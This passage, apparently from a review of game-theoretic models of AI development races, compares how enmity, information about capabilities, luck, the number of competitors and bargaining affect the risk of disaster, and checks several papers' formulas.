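With public information, the risk stops rising once enmity reaches e = 1. Suppose the leader's capability is 0.8 and the laggard's is 0.5, a gap of 0.3. At e = 0.5 the leader can choose a safety level of 0.6, because the laggard would rather accept defeat than take the risks needed to win. At e = 1 the leader has to lower its safety level to 0.3, which gives it a score of 0.5. The laggard has then given up all its precautions and also scores 0.5. Its safety level cannot fall below zero, so more enmity cannot make it faster, and the leader can stay at 0.3 (or slightly below, to be sure of winning). The disaster risk in this race is 70 percent at both e = 1 and e = 5. Averaged over all capabilities, the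 risk for two states stays at 67 percent for μ = 1 and 42 percent for μ = 2.

This ceiling depends on the 2013 model's assumptions that the better score always wins and that only the winner can cause a disaster. A laggard with an enmity above 1 would rather cause a disaster than see a rival win, but in the model it can't cause one. If it could sometimes win by luck, or if its own tests were dangerous, it would have no reason to take any care.

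With private information there is no such ceiling. A state that doesn't know whether it is ahead always keeps some precautions, so it always has some left to give up. For two states, the equilibrium safety level is x/(1 + e), up to a maximum of 1, where x is the state's own capability. This rule remains an equilibrium when e is above 1, and the risk goes on rising:

| Enmity of the two states | μ = 0.5 | μ = 1 | μ = 2 | μ = 4 |
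|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 67% | 33% | 8% |
| 2 | 89% | 78% | 56% | 19% |
| 5 | 94% | 89% | 78% | 56% |

At an enmity of 2, the states are more dangerous than the five companies until μ exceeds 6, instead of 2.9. So the finding that companies are more dangerous at high μ requires that neither state strongly prefers a disaster to defeat.

Enmity this strong can also make secrecy more dangerous than openness. Between states with an enmity of 1, private information is never more dangerous than public information, but at an enmity of 2 it is more dangerous for any μ below about 3.3. At μ = 2, the risk is 56 percent if the states hide their capabilities and 42 percent if they reveal them. When capabilities are public, the leader knows exactly how much care it can take without losing, even to a rival that takes no precautions. When they are secret, it has to guess, and the more it fears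 losing, the more safety it gives up against a rival that may be far behind.

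## Uncertain races: when knowing a rival's capability lowers the risk

The figures so far assume that the competitor with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues, whose article appeared in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in 2024, drop this assumption. They keep the payoffs of the 2013 model for two states but let luck help decide the winner. A state's score, k, is still its capability minus its safety level. The first state wins with probability

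exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂))

where m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss, and as m grows without limit it turns into the 2013 model.

Suppose two equally capable states both take full precautions, and then one of them cuts its safety level. Its chance of winning rises from 50 percent to the following:

| Decisiveness | After a cut of 0.1 | After giving up all precautions |
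|---|---|---|
| m = 1 | 52% | 73% |
| m = 5 | 62% | 99% |
| m = 20 | 88% | almost 100% |

Emery-Xu and colleagues include luck because researchers make discoveries by combining existing ideas and can't know in advance which combination will work. They expect m to be low when researchers have to search widely for an idea that works, and high when a new technology is an improved version of an old one.

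### How luck weakens the temptation to cut safety

Suppose every competitor takes full precautions and one considers cutting its own by a tiny amount, ε. If it would have won anyway, the cut lowers its payoff by ε. The cut also raises its chance of winning, but by no more than mε times its original chance. When everyone is safe, winning is worth e more than losing. If m × e is 1 or less, the cut therefore can't benefit the competitor, and full safety is an equilibrium for any number of competitors, any range of capabilities and any kind of information.

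Above that value, the outcome depends on what the states know. Two states that know they are equally capable each choose a safety level of 2/(me), capped at 1. At e = 0.9, the safety level is 0.44 when m is 5 and 0.11 when m is 20. If luck plays no part, equally capable states take no precautions.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that risk rises with m when states have no information or private information, unless there is no risk to begin with. When information is public, they prove only that risk is higher in a race without luck than in one decided almost entirely by luck. In their simulations, risk rises steeply at first, then falls slightly once m passes about 20.

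### Learning that a rival is close or far behind

Information about capabilities has two opposite effects in this model. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety to win. Solving the model for public information and e = 0.9 shows the size of both effects:

| Decisiveness | Equal capabilities | Gap of 0.5 | Gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 2 | 0% | 5% | 5% |
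| m = 5 | 56% | 41% | 10% |
| m = 10 | 78% | 53% | 9% |
| No luck | 100% | 44% | 0% |

Luck lowers the risk most when the states are equally capable, because neither can be sure of winning by taking slightly less care than the other. When the gap is wide, luck slightly raises the risk, because the laggard sometimes wins and it takes much less care than the leader.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effects with historical cases. Before October 1957, the United States and the Soviet Union each knew that the other had a satellite programme, but the Americans underestimated Soviet progress, and President Eisenhower gave speed a low priority. After Sputnik's launch revealed how far the Soviets had got, he made the American project urgent again. A test failed in December, and the first American satellite reached orbit in January 1958. South Africa hid its nuclear weapons programme and assembled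 its first weapon in 1979 without setting off a race. Their example of a wide and public gap is states such as Argentina and Brazil, which could build nuclear weapons but stay within the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

These cases illustrate the argument but don't test it. The article classifies South Africa as a case of a small gap with a capable leader, although South Africa was far behind the superpowers in nuclear weapons. Treaty members also gain access to technology and risk retaliation if they cheat, so a state could have good reasons to stay out of a race even if it did not know how far behind it was.

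### The published results on information

As in the 2013 model, private information is always at least as risky as no information. According to the article, public information is riskier than private information only when decisiveness and enmity are both high, and safer otherwise. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute this to how quickly states respond to luck. With public information and no luck, the two scores are almost tied, so even a little luck greatly reduces the leader's chance of winning. Both states then gain less from cutting safety and quickly become more careful. With private information, the scores are usually further apart, so a little luck changes less.

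Their main figure uses μ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, and the order changes at m = 6. Below that, private information is riskier, and above it public information is. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier draft of the same work, give some of the underlying numbers. At m = 4 the risk is 36 percent with private information and 31 percent with public information. At m = 7 it is 45 and 47 percent. (The draft labels these numbers e = 0.2, apparently by mistake, since solving the public case at e = 0.9 reproduces them.)

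The figure is weak evidence that public information does harm. By the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, both risks approach about 49.5 percent at these values as m grows, and their limits differ by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. The chosen μ happens to lie almost exactly where the two curves cross in a race without luck.

With its misprinted cube corrected to a square, the article's condition for public information to be the riskier kind in a race without luck becomes, for μ of at least 1 + e,

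μ > ((1 + e)² + e²)/(3e)

At e = 0.5, the threshold is about 2.4 under the printed condition and about 1.7 under the corrected one. The corrected formula applies only up to an enmity of about 0.62. Above that, the curves cross at a μ below 1 + e, where the 2013 formula for private information takes its other form. At e = 0.9, the printed condition gives 2.8, but the curves actually cross at about 1.44. The misprint therefore makes public information look harmless over a range where, without luck, it does some harm.

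### A doubt about the private-information formula

The formula for private information appears to have a more serious problem. When μ is close to 0, both states have almost the same capability, so information about it matters little and all three kinds of information should lead to the same safety level. At e = 1, the no-information and public-information results both give 2/m, but the private-information formula gives only about 1.39/m. That can't be an equilibrium, because a state whose rival chose 1.39/m would do best to choose about 1.72/m.

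The proof in the 2022 draft shows the likely cause of the error. It treats the rival as if it chose its safety level knowing how lucky it would be, although in the model nobody knows this in advance. The error disappears in a race without luck, where the formula agrees with the 2013 model. In an uncertain race, it makes states with private information look more reckless than they would be.

The next table compares the published risks for μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9 with an approximate numerical solution of the private-information game as the article describes it.

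| Decisiveness | No information | Private, published formula | Private, solved directly | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 4 | 0% | 36% | about 23% | 31% |
| m = 7 | 7% | 45% | about 39% | 47% |
| No luck | 20% | 49% | 49% | 49% |

When the model is solved directly, private information is about 8 points safer than public information at both m = 4 and m = 7. This reverses the published order at m = 4, and luck no longer makes public information the safer choice. Having no information is still the safest case.

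This check covers only one combination of μ and enmity, so it doesn't show that public information is always worse. In the 2013 model, public information is safer than private information when μ and enmity are both low, and this should still hold when luck matters only a little. But the claim that public information becomes safer as luck grows, even between hostile states, needs a new proof.

The broader dispute about openness therefore remains unsettled. Armstrong and colleagues recommend secrecy about capabilities unless μ and enmity are both low. Emery-Xu and colleagues recommend disclosure when decisiveness is low and secrecy when it is high, and they suggest that states use shared technology or payments to get weak laggards to leave the race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* sides with Armstrong and colleagues, conjecturing that states unsure of their relative capability would find a joint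 pause easier to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh favour transparency about capabilities because a firm that can hide its progress can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

### When the loser's system is also dangerous

In the version where the loser's precautions also matter, Emery-Xu and colleagues give the winner's safety level a weight of γ and the loser's a weight of 1 − γ. If the first state wins, the chance of avoiding a disaster is

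γs₁ + (1 − γ)s₂

At γ = 1 this is the original model, and at γ = 0.5 both states matter equally.

The effect is clearest when the states have no information, because both then choose the same safety level. Spreading the risk multiplies that level by γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e), unless the cap of 1 on safety levels applies. With μ = 1.44, e = 0.9 and m = 5, the disaster risk rises from 1 percent when it depends only on the winner's safety level to 46 percent when it depends equally on both states' levels. At m = 10, it rises from 11 to 51 percent.

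A state's precautions still lower its chance of winning, but at γ = 0.5 they account for only half of what makes its own victory safe. They also make its rival's victory safer, but the state hardly values that at e = 0.9. Economists call this a public-good problem.

When states know something about their capabilities, a second effect adds to the first. The loser is usually the less capable state, and less capable states tend to take less care, so giving the loser more weight makes careless work count for more in the total. In the article's simulations, the risk rises with the loser's share under all three kinds of information.

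With more than two competitors, the 2022 draft divides the losers' weight equally among them. If every competitor then has the same weight, 1/n, and none has any information, the equilibrium safety level is multiplied by

1/n + (1 − 1/n)(1 − e)

This is 0.84 for five companies with an enmity of 0.2, and 0.5 for two states with an enmity of 1. The companies lose much less safety because a mildly hostile company still gains from making a rival's success safe, whereas a fully hostile state gains nothing. Dangerous losers are therefore a bigger problem for the states, although the companies have more losers.

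How much the losers matter depends on how the technology arrives. Emery and colleagues expect γ to be close to 1 if one developer suddenly finds the right algorithm and the others can copy a safe version of it. If progress is gradual, the other developers also have powerful systems by the time one wins, and the weights are more equal. A loser might also build its own system after the race, which *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* leaves for future work.

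### Companies and states in an uncertain race

The five companies have better odds of full safety than the two states, mainly because their enmity is lower. With an enmity of 0.2, full safety is an equilibrium among the companies up to m = 5, even if two of them are equally capable. The two states, with an enmity of 1, can count on this equilibrium only up to m = 1.

In the 2013 model, the companies were the more dangerous group at high μ because the top two were often close and knew it. Luck removes most of this danger while m is low. If n competitors know they are equally capable, each chooses a safety level of n/((n − 1)me), up to a maximum of 1, which gives the following risks:

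| Decisiveness | Five equal companies, e = 0.2 | Two equal states, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| m = 2 | 0% | 0% |
| m = 5 | 0% | 60% |
| m = 10 | 38% | 80% |
| m = 20 | 69% | 90% |
| No luck | 100% | 100% |

Having five companies instead of two still reduces safety, but by less than half. Raising enmity from 0.2 to 1 divides safety by five, unless the cap of 1 on safety applies. The companies' advantage shrinks as the race becomes more decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues likewise find that when decisiveness is high, or when winner and loser matter about equally, the risk can approach its maximum even at low enmity.

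The states' poor intelligence about each other's capability could raise or lower their risk, depending on which solution for private information is right. In the published results, it tends to raise the risk. At m = 4 and an enmity of 0.9, secrecy increases it from 31 to 36 percent. When the same game is solved directly, secrecy lowers it to about 23 percent. Enmity affects the risk more than secrecy does under either solution. At m = 4, reducing enmity from 0.9 to 0.2 would make full safety an equilibrium regardless of what the states knew.

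If "poor intelligence" means that the states don't know their own capability either, luck helps them much more. At m = 4, two states with an enmity of 0.9 and no information would face no risk if only the winner's precautions mattered.

### Is AI development decisive?

Nobody has measured m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to quantify and suggest using developers' confidence as a sign. Developers who expect rapid progress, or are sure of the key technical facts, probably believe that m is high. They trace a rise in m during the wartime bomb projects, as physicists became more certain that a weapon would work.

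The 2022 draft applies the idea to AI. If developers can reach the goal by running known algorithms on more computing power, the gap between leader and laggard should be decisive, especially if dangerous abilities appear suddenly at a certain scale. If the goal requires new ideas, a less capable team might find them first. The draft cites the large and fairly predictable gains from training on more data with more computing power, which would support a high m.

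But predictable returns to computing power show only that a lead in computing power is decisive, not that cutting safety is. In the model, a unit of capability and a unit of safety have the same effect on the score, so a single m covers both. In practice, a company that skips a month of testing gains a month, which may matter little against a rival with twice as many chips. In the model, that would be a race with a high m but also a high μ, and a high μ makes the race safer.

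Frequent changes of lead among companies would also be hard to interpret. They could mean that luck matters a great deal, which would make cutting corners less tempting. Or the companies could be almost equally capable, with small advantages deciding who is ahead at any moment, which is the most dangerous case in the model. To tell these apart, one would need to know whether companies that cut their testing time tend to overtake those that don't.

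Decisiveness also affects whether states would agree to stop. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* uses the same contest formula, with a parameter σ equal to 1/m. It describes σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but somebody always wins in the formula, so σ measures only how much luck affects who wins. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race, a joint pause is an equilibrium only if a disaster is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good when m = 10, or at least 0.76 times as bad when m = 5.

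The states' choices depend on the decisiveness they perceive, which may differ from the true value. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about rapid and certain progress could therefore add risk by itself. Even a state that thinks luck matters might cut its own safety if it believes its rival sees the race as decisive, because it would then expect the rival to cut corners.

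## Models of hostile states: enmity and the gap between leader and laggard

In the models so far, each state chooses its safety level once, so a state that is behind can't wait to see whether it catches up, and a state that is ahead can't use its lead for more testing. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper, two states learn about a risky technology over time and decide in each period whether to use it yet.

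### Waiting, a safer version or a riskier one

Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and both states can see both levels. After each period, a state below level 3 has a fixed chance of moving up one level. A state can wait, or it can deploy a version of the technology up to its own level. A state at level 2 can therefore deploy either a level-2 version or a level-1 version that it understands better. The level-2 version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster. A state at level 1 has no safer version to deploy, so it must wait or take the full risk. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and wins safely.

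An attempt below level 3 can win the race, cause a disaster, or fail harmlessly and leave the race to continue. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and both get −1 after a disaster. These payoffs are each 1 lower than in the 2013 model, so enmity (e) means the same thing in both models.

The states respond only to current knowledge levels, not to past conduct, which rules out promises and punishments. When the model has several equilibria, the paper reports the one with the lowest disaster risk, so its results describe the best case.

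### When the laggard gambles

Suppose the laggard is at level 1 and expects to lose if it waits. Let d be the chance that an attempt causes a disaster, and a the chance that it ends the race, either by winning or by causing a disaster. Waiting is worth −e. A single attempt is worth −d − (1 − a)e, because the laggard still expects to lose if the attempt fails harmlessly. The attempt is therefore better when

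e × a > d

If an attempt has a 30 percent chance of winning and a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, the laggard gambles when its enmity is above 0.4. With a 5 percent chance of winning and the same risk of disaster, it gambles when its enmity is above 0.8. A laggard that gambles is therefore both hostile and fairly capable. In the full model, the chance of catching up makes the laggard more patient, while the chance that the leader causes a disaster makes it less patient.

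Catching up makes a gambling laggard more careful, because at level 2 it can get the same performance from a version it understands better and is no longer likely to lose.

The next table uses one of the paper's sets of parameter values. A state has an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster when it deploys the most capable version it can, and a 1 percent chance when it deploys one level below that. Solving the model for a level-1 attempt that ends the race 14 percent of the time gives these overall risks:

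| Enmity | One state ahead | Both states at level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.15 | 3% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 7% | 7% |
| 0.9 | 41% | 7% |

At an enmity of 0.1, both states wait until one of them has mastered the technology. At 0.15, they also wait while one is ahead, but deploy the safer version if the laggard catches up. At 0.5, the leader deploys the safer version immediately and the laggard waits. At 0.9, the laggard gambles, although each attempt has only a 3 percent chance of winning and an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster.

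According to the paper, a close race is more dangerous than one with a gap when enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak, and less dangerous when enmity is high and the laggard is capable. In this example, a close race adds about 3 percentage points to the risk at an enmity of 0.15 and less than 0.1 points at 0.5, but a gap multiplies the risk by six at 0.9. The sixfold increase depends on a level-1 attempt having a 3 percent chance of winning. If the chance were 0.5 percent, the laggard would wait even at an enmity of 0.9, and the risk would be about 8 percent.

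The laggard is more dangerous in *Safety Not Guaranteed* than in the 2013 model because it can deploy first or succeed after the leader has failed. In the 2013 model, the leader always wins, so the laggard's recklessness does no harm.

The result also depends on each state knowing whether it is ahead or behind, which it may not know if it has poor intelligence about its rival. A laggard that believes it is level may be patient, while a leader that believes it is behind may gamble.

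### Enmity and safer technology

Enmity can only raise the risk in this model, because without it states would have no reason to cut corners. The paper describes this as a robust pattern, not a formal proposition.

Making the technology safer can have either effect. Suppose that researchers reduce the chance that the most capable version causes a disaster. Each use becomes safer, but states may now use it when they would previously have waited or chosen a less capable version. This is called risk compensation. The table shows the overall risk when one state starts ahead, calculated from another of the paper's sets of parameter values:

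| Chance that the most capable version causes a disaster | Overall risk, e = 0.3 | Overall risk, e = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4% | 8% |
| 25% | 4% | 27% |
| 16% | 17% | 17% |
| 10% | 11% | 11% |

Reducing the danger per use from 25 to 16 percent lowers the overall risk for the more hostile pair from 27 to 17 percent, because they were already deploying their most capable versions. The same improvement raises the risk for the milder pair from 4 to 17 percent, because it leads them to start deploying theirs too. Further improvements lower the risk for both pairs.

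The jumps are this sharp partly because states have only a few versions to choose from. Still, the argument fits some real decisions. The paper points out that major militaries have held back from fully autonomous weapons for fear of terrible mistakes, and that a partial improvement in safety could lead them to deploy weapons that are still dangerous. It suggests that researchers might sometimes do better to make a less powerful version safer, or to delay sharing a safety advance until it is large enough to reduce the total risk.

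### When a worse disaster deters nobody

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker conclusion about two states that are deciding when to deploy artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The system is worth V if it works, which happens with probability π, and deploying it costs I. If it fails, both states lose D. The second state gets a share S of the value. The expected payoffs are

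leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from a disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same whether a state leads or follows, so it cancels out when the state compares the two. A state therefore prefers to lead when V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), however large D is. But deployment has a positive expected value only when V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π). Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region".

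Suppose π is 0.8, I is 10, D is 100 and the winner takes everything. States prefer to lead once V exceeds 12.5, but deployment is worthwhile only above 37.5. At V = 20, the leader expects −14 and the follower −20, so each would rather lead. If D rises to 1,000, the lower limit stays at 12.5 and the upper one rises to 262.5. (Tan's proposition that the region grows with D subtracts the limits in the wrong order, but the result itself is correct.)

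This conclusion depends on what a state expects its rival to do. If neither state deployed, both would get 0, which is better than −14, so a state that trusted its rival to hold back would hold back too. Tan rules this out by assuming that the race is already under way and that the rival will accelerate. He has a reason to doubt that restraint would last, since a growing prize gives each state a motive to move just before the other. But a worse disaster fails to deter states only if they think that deploying doesn't change how likely it is.

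The two probabilities must also match exactly. When each state thinks its own system would be safer, a worse disaster makes it deploy sooner. In the example, a state that puts its rival's chance of success at 0.75 instead of 0.8 prefers to lead at V = 6.25 instead of 12.5. Tan calls this extra motive the "saviour premium". By the same formula, a state that thought its rival's system safer, and put its chance of success at 0.85, would wait until V reached 18.75. Hostile states seem more likely to distrust each other's safety work than to think it better than their own, so the premium probably makes their race worse.

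### When self-interest favours a pause

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a state can affect the danger by stopping. A state receives 1 if it wins safely, 1 − W if its rival wins safely and −C if there is a disaster. A state that races has a 15 percent chance of causing a disaster if it wins. The earlier examples from this paper involved equally capable states, but when one state is ahead, the leader and the laggard need different reasons to stop.

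If its rival pauses, a state prefers to pause too when

C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − exp(−0.15m)) × (its rival's chance of winning if neither races) − 1

where m is the decisiveness of the race. The leader's rival has a low chance of winning, so even a modest fear of disaster is enough to make the leader pause. The laggard's rival has a high chance, so the laggard must fear a disaster more. For a winner-takes-all race with m = 10, the paper's formulas give these minimum values of C:

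| Leader's advantage in capability | Leader pauses if the laggard does | Laggard pauses if the leader does | Leader pauses even if the laggard races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| 0.2 | any | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| 0.3 | any | 3.9 | any |

Suppose a disaster is twice as bad as a safe win is good (C = 2). Two equal states can sustain a joint pause, although joint racing is also an equilibrium. If the leader has an advantage of 0.1, the laggard would race even if the leader paused, and the leader would then race as well. If the advantage is 0.2, the leader pauses even though the laggard races, a situation termed "subversion" in the paper. The disaster risk is then about 6 percent, compared with 15 percent if both race, because the careful leader still wins about 62 percent of the time.

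A small gap is therefore the most dangerous of these cases. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a larger gap is more dangerous than a small one when enmity is high, because a laggard whose only chance of winning is to gamble can cause a disaster before the leader wins. In both models, the laggard is harder to restrain than the leader.

The paper argues that governments' fear of losing control is growing, which would make a pause more likely. Its evidence is mostly expert statements, American opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments have set up since 2023. None of this measures whether a government considers a disaster 1.6 times as bad as victory would be good, let alone 3.6 times. The paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence.

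### Enmity as a final loss or as relative power

The three models describe hostility differently. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, e is how bad losing is compared with a disaster. In the moratorium model, W combines hostility with the military advantage of winning and any benefits that reach the loser. W alone overstates enmity when states fear a disaster, because defeat then looks less bad by comparison. On the 2013 scale, enmity is W/(1 + C), and two equal states with m = 10 can sustain a joint pause if their enmity is at most 0.39. With a gap of 0.2, the laggard's enmity must be at most 0.22.

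Tan's model has no separate parameter for enmity. A rival's success matters only because the follower gets a share S of the value instead of the leader's 1 − S. When S is 0, the follower's payoff from a rival's safe win is 0, the same as if nobody had deployed, even though Tan writes that AGI would destroy the loser's sovereignty. In the example with V = 20 and D = 100, enmity on the 2013 scale is only about 0.17, leaving aside the cost of deployment. The states still race because each assumes the other will deploy.

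In other models, states value relative power throughout the race. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* takes this approach but leaves out disasters. Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022) includes both relative power and shared danger. In its model, each state gets half the value of knowledge that both have, and the leader gets the full value of knowledge that only it has. If the leader shares a unit of knowledge, it therefore loses exactly what the laggard gains, though it may still want to share.

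### Paying the laggard with knowledge

In Stafford and Trager's model, two states do costly research that sometimes leads to discoveries and sometimes to accidents that harm both. One future discovery will produce "transformative AI", but nobody knows which. In every period after that discovery, the state that made it first benefits and the other is harmed.

The states can avoid a race with a bargain. The laggard stops its research, and the leader hands over one older piece of knowledge each time it makes a discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If the laggard does research or the leader fails to share, both return to racing permanently. Under the bargain, the leader is certain to reach transformative AI first, the laggard gains knowledge without paying for research, and both face fewer accidents.

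When ordinary advances are valuable enough that even a distant laggard would keep researching, the bargain works only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one example, the laggard must be exactly two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, it prefers to try to overtake, and if it is three or more behind, the leader no longer fears it enough to share. When ordinary advances are worth less, a distant laggard may accept the bargain or drop out without one. When they are worth too much, no bargain works at any gap.

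The bargain can also fail because too little is at stake. In the same example, reducing the penalty for losing from 4 to 1 makes the laggard willing to give up whatever the gap, but the leader is no longer willing to share at any gap. The penalty for losing is the closest thing to enmity in this model, so here greater enmity can prevent a race. This does not happen in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, where states cannot make agreements that depend on past behaviour. The finding that enmity never reduces danger may therefore not hold once states can bargain.

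Paying the laggard with money is sometimes less reliable than paying with knowledge. If the laggard takes money and stops research, it falls further behind, and eventually the leader has no reason to keep paying. A laggard that foresees this will start racing while its threat to race still matters, and a leader that foresees that response may never pay. Knowledge, by contrast, keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race. Money can still work where knowledge does not, and when discoveries are slow, the payments may last long enough to satisfy the laggard.

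Poor intelligence makes the bargain harder but not always impossible. In one extension, the leader can't see whether the laggard is secretly doing research. The laggard may still keep its promise if transformative AI is a long way off or accidents would do a lot of damage. In another, the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, so the leader shares them on a fixed schedule. An unlucky leader may have nothing new to share, and the laggard can't distinguish bad luck from cheating. In each extension, only one state lacks information about the other, so neither covers two rivals with poor intelligence about each other.

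Stafford and Trager use the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as their historical case. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and got help with civilian nuclear technology, some of it through the International Atomic Energy Agency. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that one historian rejects this reading of the treaty, that security guarantees also mattered, and that some studies link civilian assistance to a greater likelihood that states seek weapons. The case shows that states will sign such a bargain, but it doesn't show how much of their restraint came from the treaty.

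### What carries over to companies

Under the rule for a laggard that expects to lose, a company with an enmity of 0.2 gambles only if disasters make up less than 20% of the attempts that end the race, while a state with an enmity of 0.9 gambles if they make up less than 90%. A mildly hostile company that has fallen behind is therefore much less dangerous than a very hostile state in the same position.

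Companies also have more ways to leave the race. A laggard can merge with a rival, license a rival's model or turn to a different product. Each option makes losing less harmful to the laggard, which lowers its enmity as the model defines it. *Safety Not Guaranteed* makes a similar point about states, which can usually invest in other technologies or other sources of power. The paper also treats enmity as a measure of desperation, and it cites a whistleblower's claims about Facebook as an example of a desperate company taking wider risks to protect a shrinking market share.

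Risk compensation may be a bigger problem for companies, because it is strongest among competitors that have been holding back. With the parameter values in the risk compensation table, two competitors with an enmity of 0.2 can both wait until the technology is safe if the most capable version has at least about a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster. If researchers reduce that chance to 8 percent, the competitors deploy it and the overall risk rises from 0 to about 9 percent.

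Payments are easier for companies than for states because courts can enforce contracts. Stafford and Trager note that a single payment fails without such enforcement, since the laggard could take the money and continue to race. They also suggest that a leader could let the laggard use its technology without revealing how it works, for example through an API, which lets other software use a model. A company that relied on this access and stopped its own research could no longer threaten to resume the race, so it would need a contract that the leader couldn't easily end. Competition law may also prevent payments between companies, since it generally forbids them to pay rivals to stay out of a market.

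Governments can change companies' payoffs, but nobody can easily do the same to powerful states. Tan proposes that developers post a deposit before deployment and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. Only the leader would pay, so this cost would not cancel out. To match the social optimum, the deposit would have to be twice what a disaster would cost one competitor. Tan admits that no developer could pay that much, but a smaller deposit would still delay deployment. Alternatively, developers could agree to share the prize. In the example with D at 100, the follower would need 40 percent of the value.

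The number of companies complicates all these comparisons. In a version of *Safety Not Guaranteed* with three competitors, one leader and two laggards are the safest arrangement when enmity is fairly low or the laggards are weak. Three evenly matched competitors are safest when enmity is high and the laggards are capable. Between these conditions, two leaders and one laggard can be safest. The knowledge-sharing model has only two competitors. A leading company with four rivals might have to satisfy all of them at once, and a gap that suits a bargain with one rival could be too small or too large for a bargain with another.

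## Models of companies: how many there are and how resources and profits are divided

In most of the models so far, competitors have capability or knowledge but no budget. A company has a limited number of engineers and chips, and those it assigns to safety can't also make its AI more capable. It also earns profits, which it can promise to share. In models that include budgets and profits, an extra competitor can raise or lower the risk, depending mainly on how much of the danger a reckless company bears itself.

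### A pool of resources divided between speed and safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed gives a firm a better chance of reaching AGI first, while safety makes a disaster less likely but delays arrival. When more firms divide a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster. If the number of firms is below a critical level, they expect to gain from AGI, but above that level they keep racing even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off.

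A simplified example with the same ingredients shows how such a number can arise, though its formulas are new and not the paper's. Each of n firms puts a share q of its resources into speed, and its chance of arriving at any moment is proportional to the amount. If it arrives first, its AGI causes a disaster with probability q. A safe win is worth V, a disaster costs every firm D, and losing safely is worth nothing. Firms prefer earlier gains to later ones. The critical number is then

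n* = 2 + V/D

If V is twice D, the critical number is four. With four firms, each puts a third of its resources into speed. Each has a one in six chance of winning safely, an expected gain of V/6, and faces a one in three chance of a disaster, an expected loss of V/6. With a fifth firm, the expected loss exceeds the expected gain. If D equals V, the critical number falls to three.

UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where Dziuda works, published an account of the research in which she explains why firms don't drop out of the race. A firm that withdraws would still suffer from a rival's disaster, so it may as well compete for the prize. The account suggests that this is why some company leaders warn about AI while investing heavily in it, and why firms may want rules that bind all of them.

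More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that they lower the risk of disaster when there are fewer firms than the critical number and raise it when there are more. In the simplified example, this is because staying in the race has positive value when there are few firms. Extra resources raise that value by bringing the expected gain closer, so a firm has less reason to hurry. With many firms, the value is negative because a rival will probably take the prize or cause a disaster. Extra resources bring that outcome closer, so a firm has more reason to try to reach AGI first.

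When V is twice D, the disaster risk is about 33 percent if resources are very scarce, however many firms there are. As resources grow, the risk falls towards 25 percent with two firms and rises towards 36 percent with six. Limiting computing power could therefore raise the risk in a market with few firms. According to UChicago Harris, Dziuda favours having fewer competitors and giving each one more support.

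The same example shows how much the results depend on the pool being fixed. The table compares firms that divide one pool with firms that each bring a budget half that size. It assumes a discount rate of 5 percent a year and a pool that would produce AGI at a rate of 60 percent a year if all of it were spent on speed.

| Firms | Disaster risk, one pool divided | Disaster risk, separate budgets |
|---|---|---|
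| 2 | 28% | 28% |
| 3 | 31% | 31% |
| 5 | 34% | 35% |
| 10 | 37% | 37% |

The risk rises almost equally in both columns because competition between the firms causes the increase. Sharing the pool mainly affects timing. Ten firms with separate budgets would reach AGI about five times as fast as ten firms dividing the pool.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that adding a cautious public project as a competitor can sometimes improve welfare, partly because private firms respond by taking more care.

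### Why another model finds two competitors the worst case

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. In its model, each player chooses how powerful and unrestricted to make its technology. If any player's technology exceeds an unknown threshold, everyone suffers a disaster. Otherwise, more powerful technology gives a player a better chance of winning a prize. The only disadvantage of restraint is a lower chance of winning, and there is no pool to divide.

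In this model, all players choose the same level of power. Only the most powerful technology determines the risk, so a player below the top level could increase its chance of winning without adding any danger. The danger is greatest with two players as long as the prize is worth no more than the loss from a disaster, which corresponds to an enmity of at most 0.5 on the 2013 scale. According to the paper's formula, a third player can increase the danger at higher enmity.

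The models disagree because they differ in who bears the added risk. In Polborn's model, when the players are level and one goes further, that player bears the whole increase in risk, however many rivals it has. More rivals reduce its possible gain, because a small increase in power is less likely to beat all of them. In the resource example, a firm's recklessness matters only if that firm wins. With more firms, each is less likely to cause a disaster and more likely to suffer one caused by a rival.

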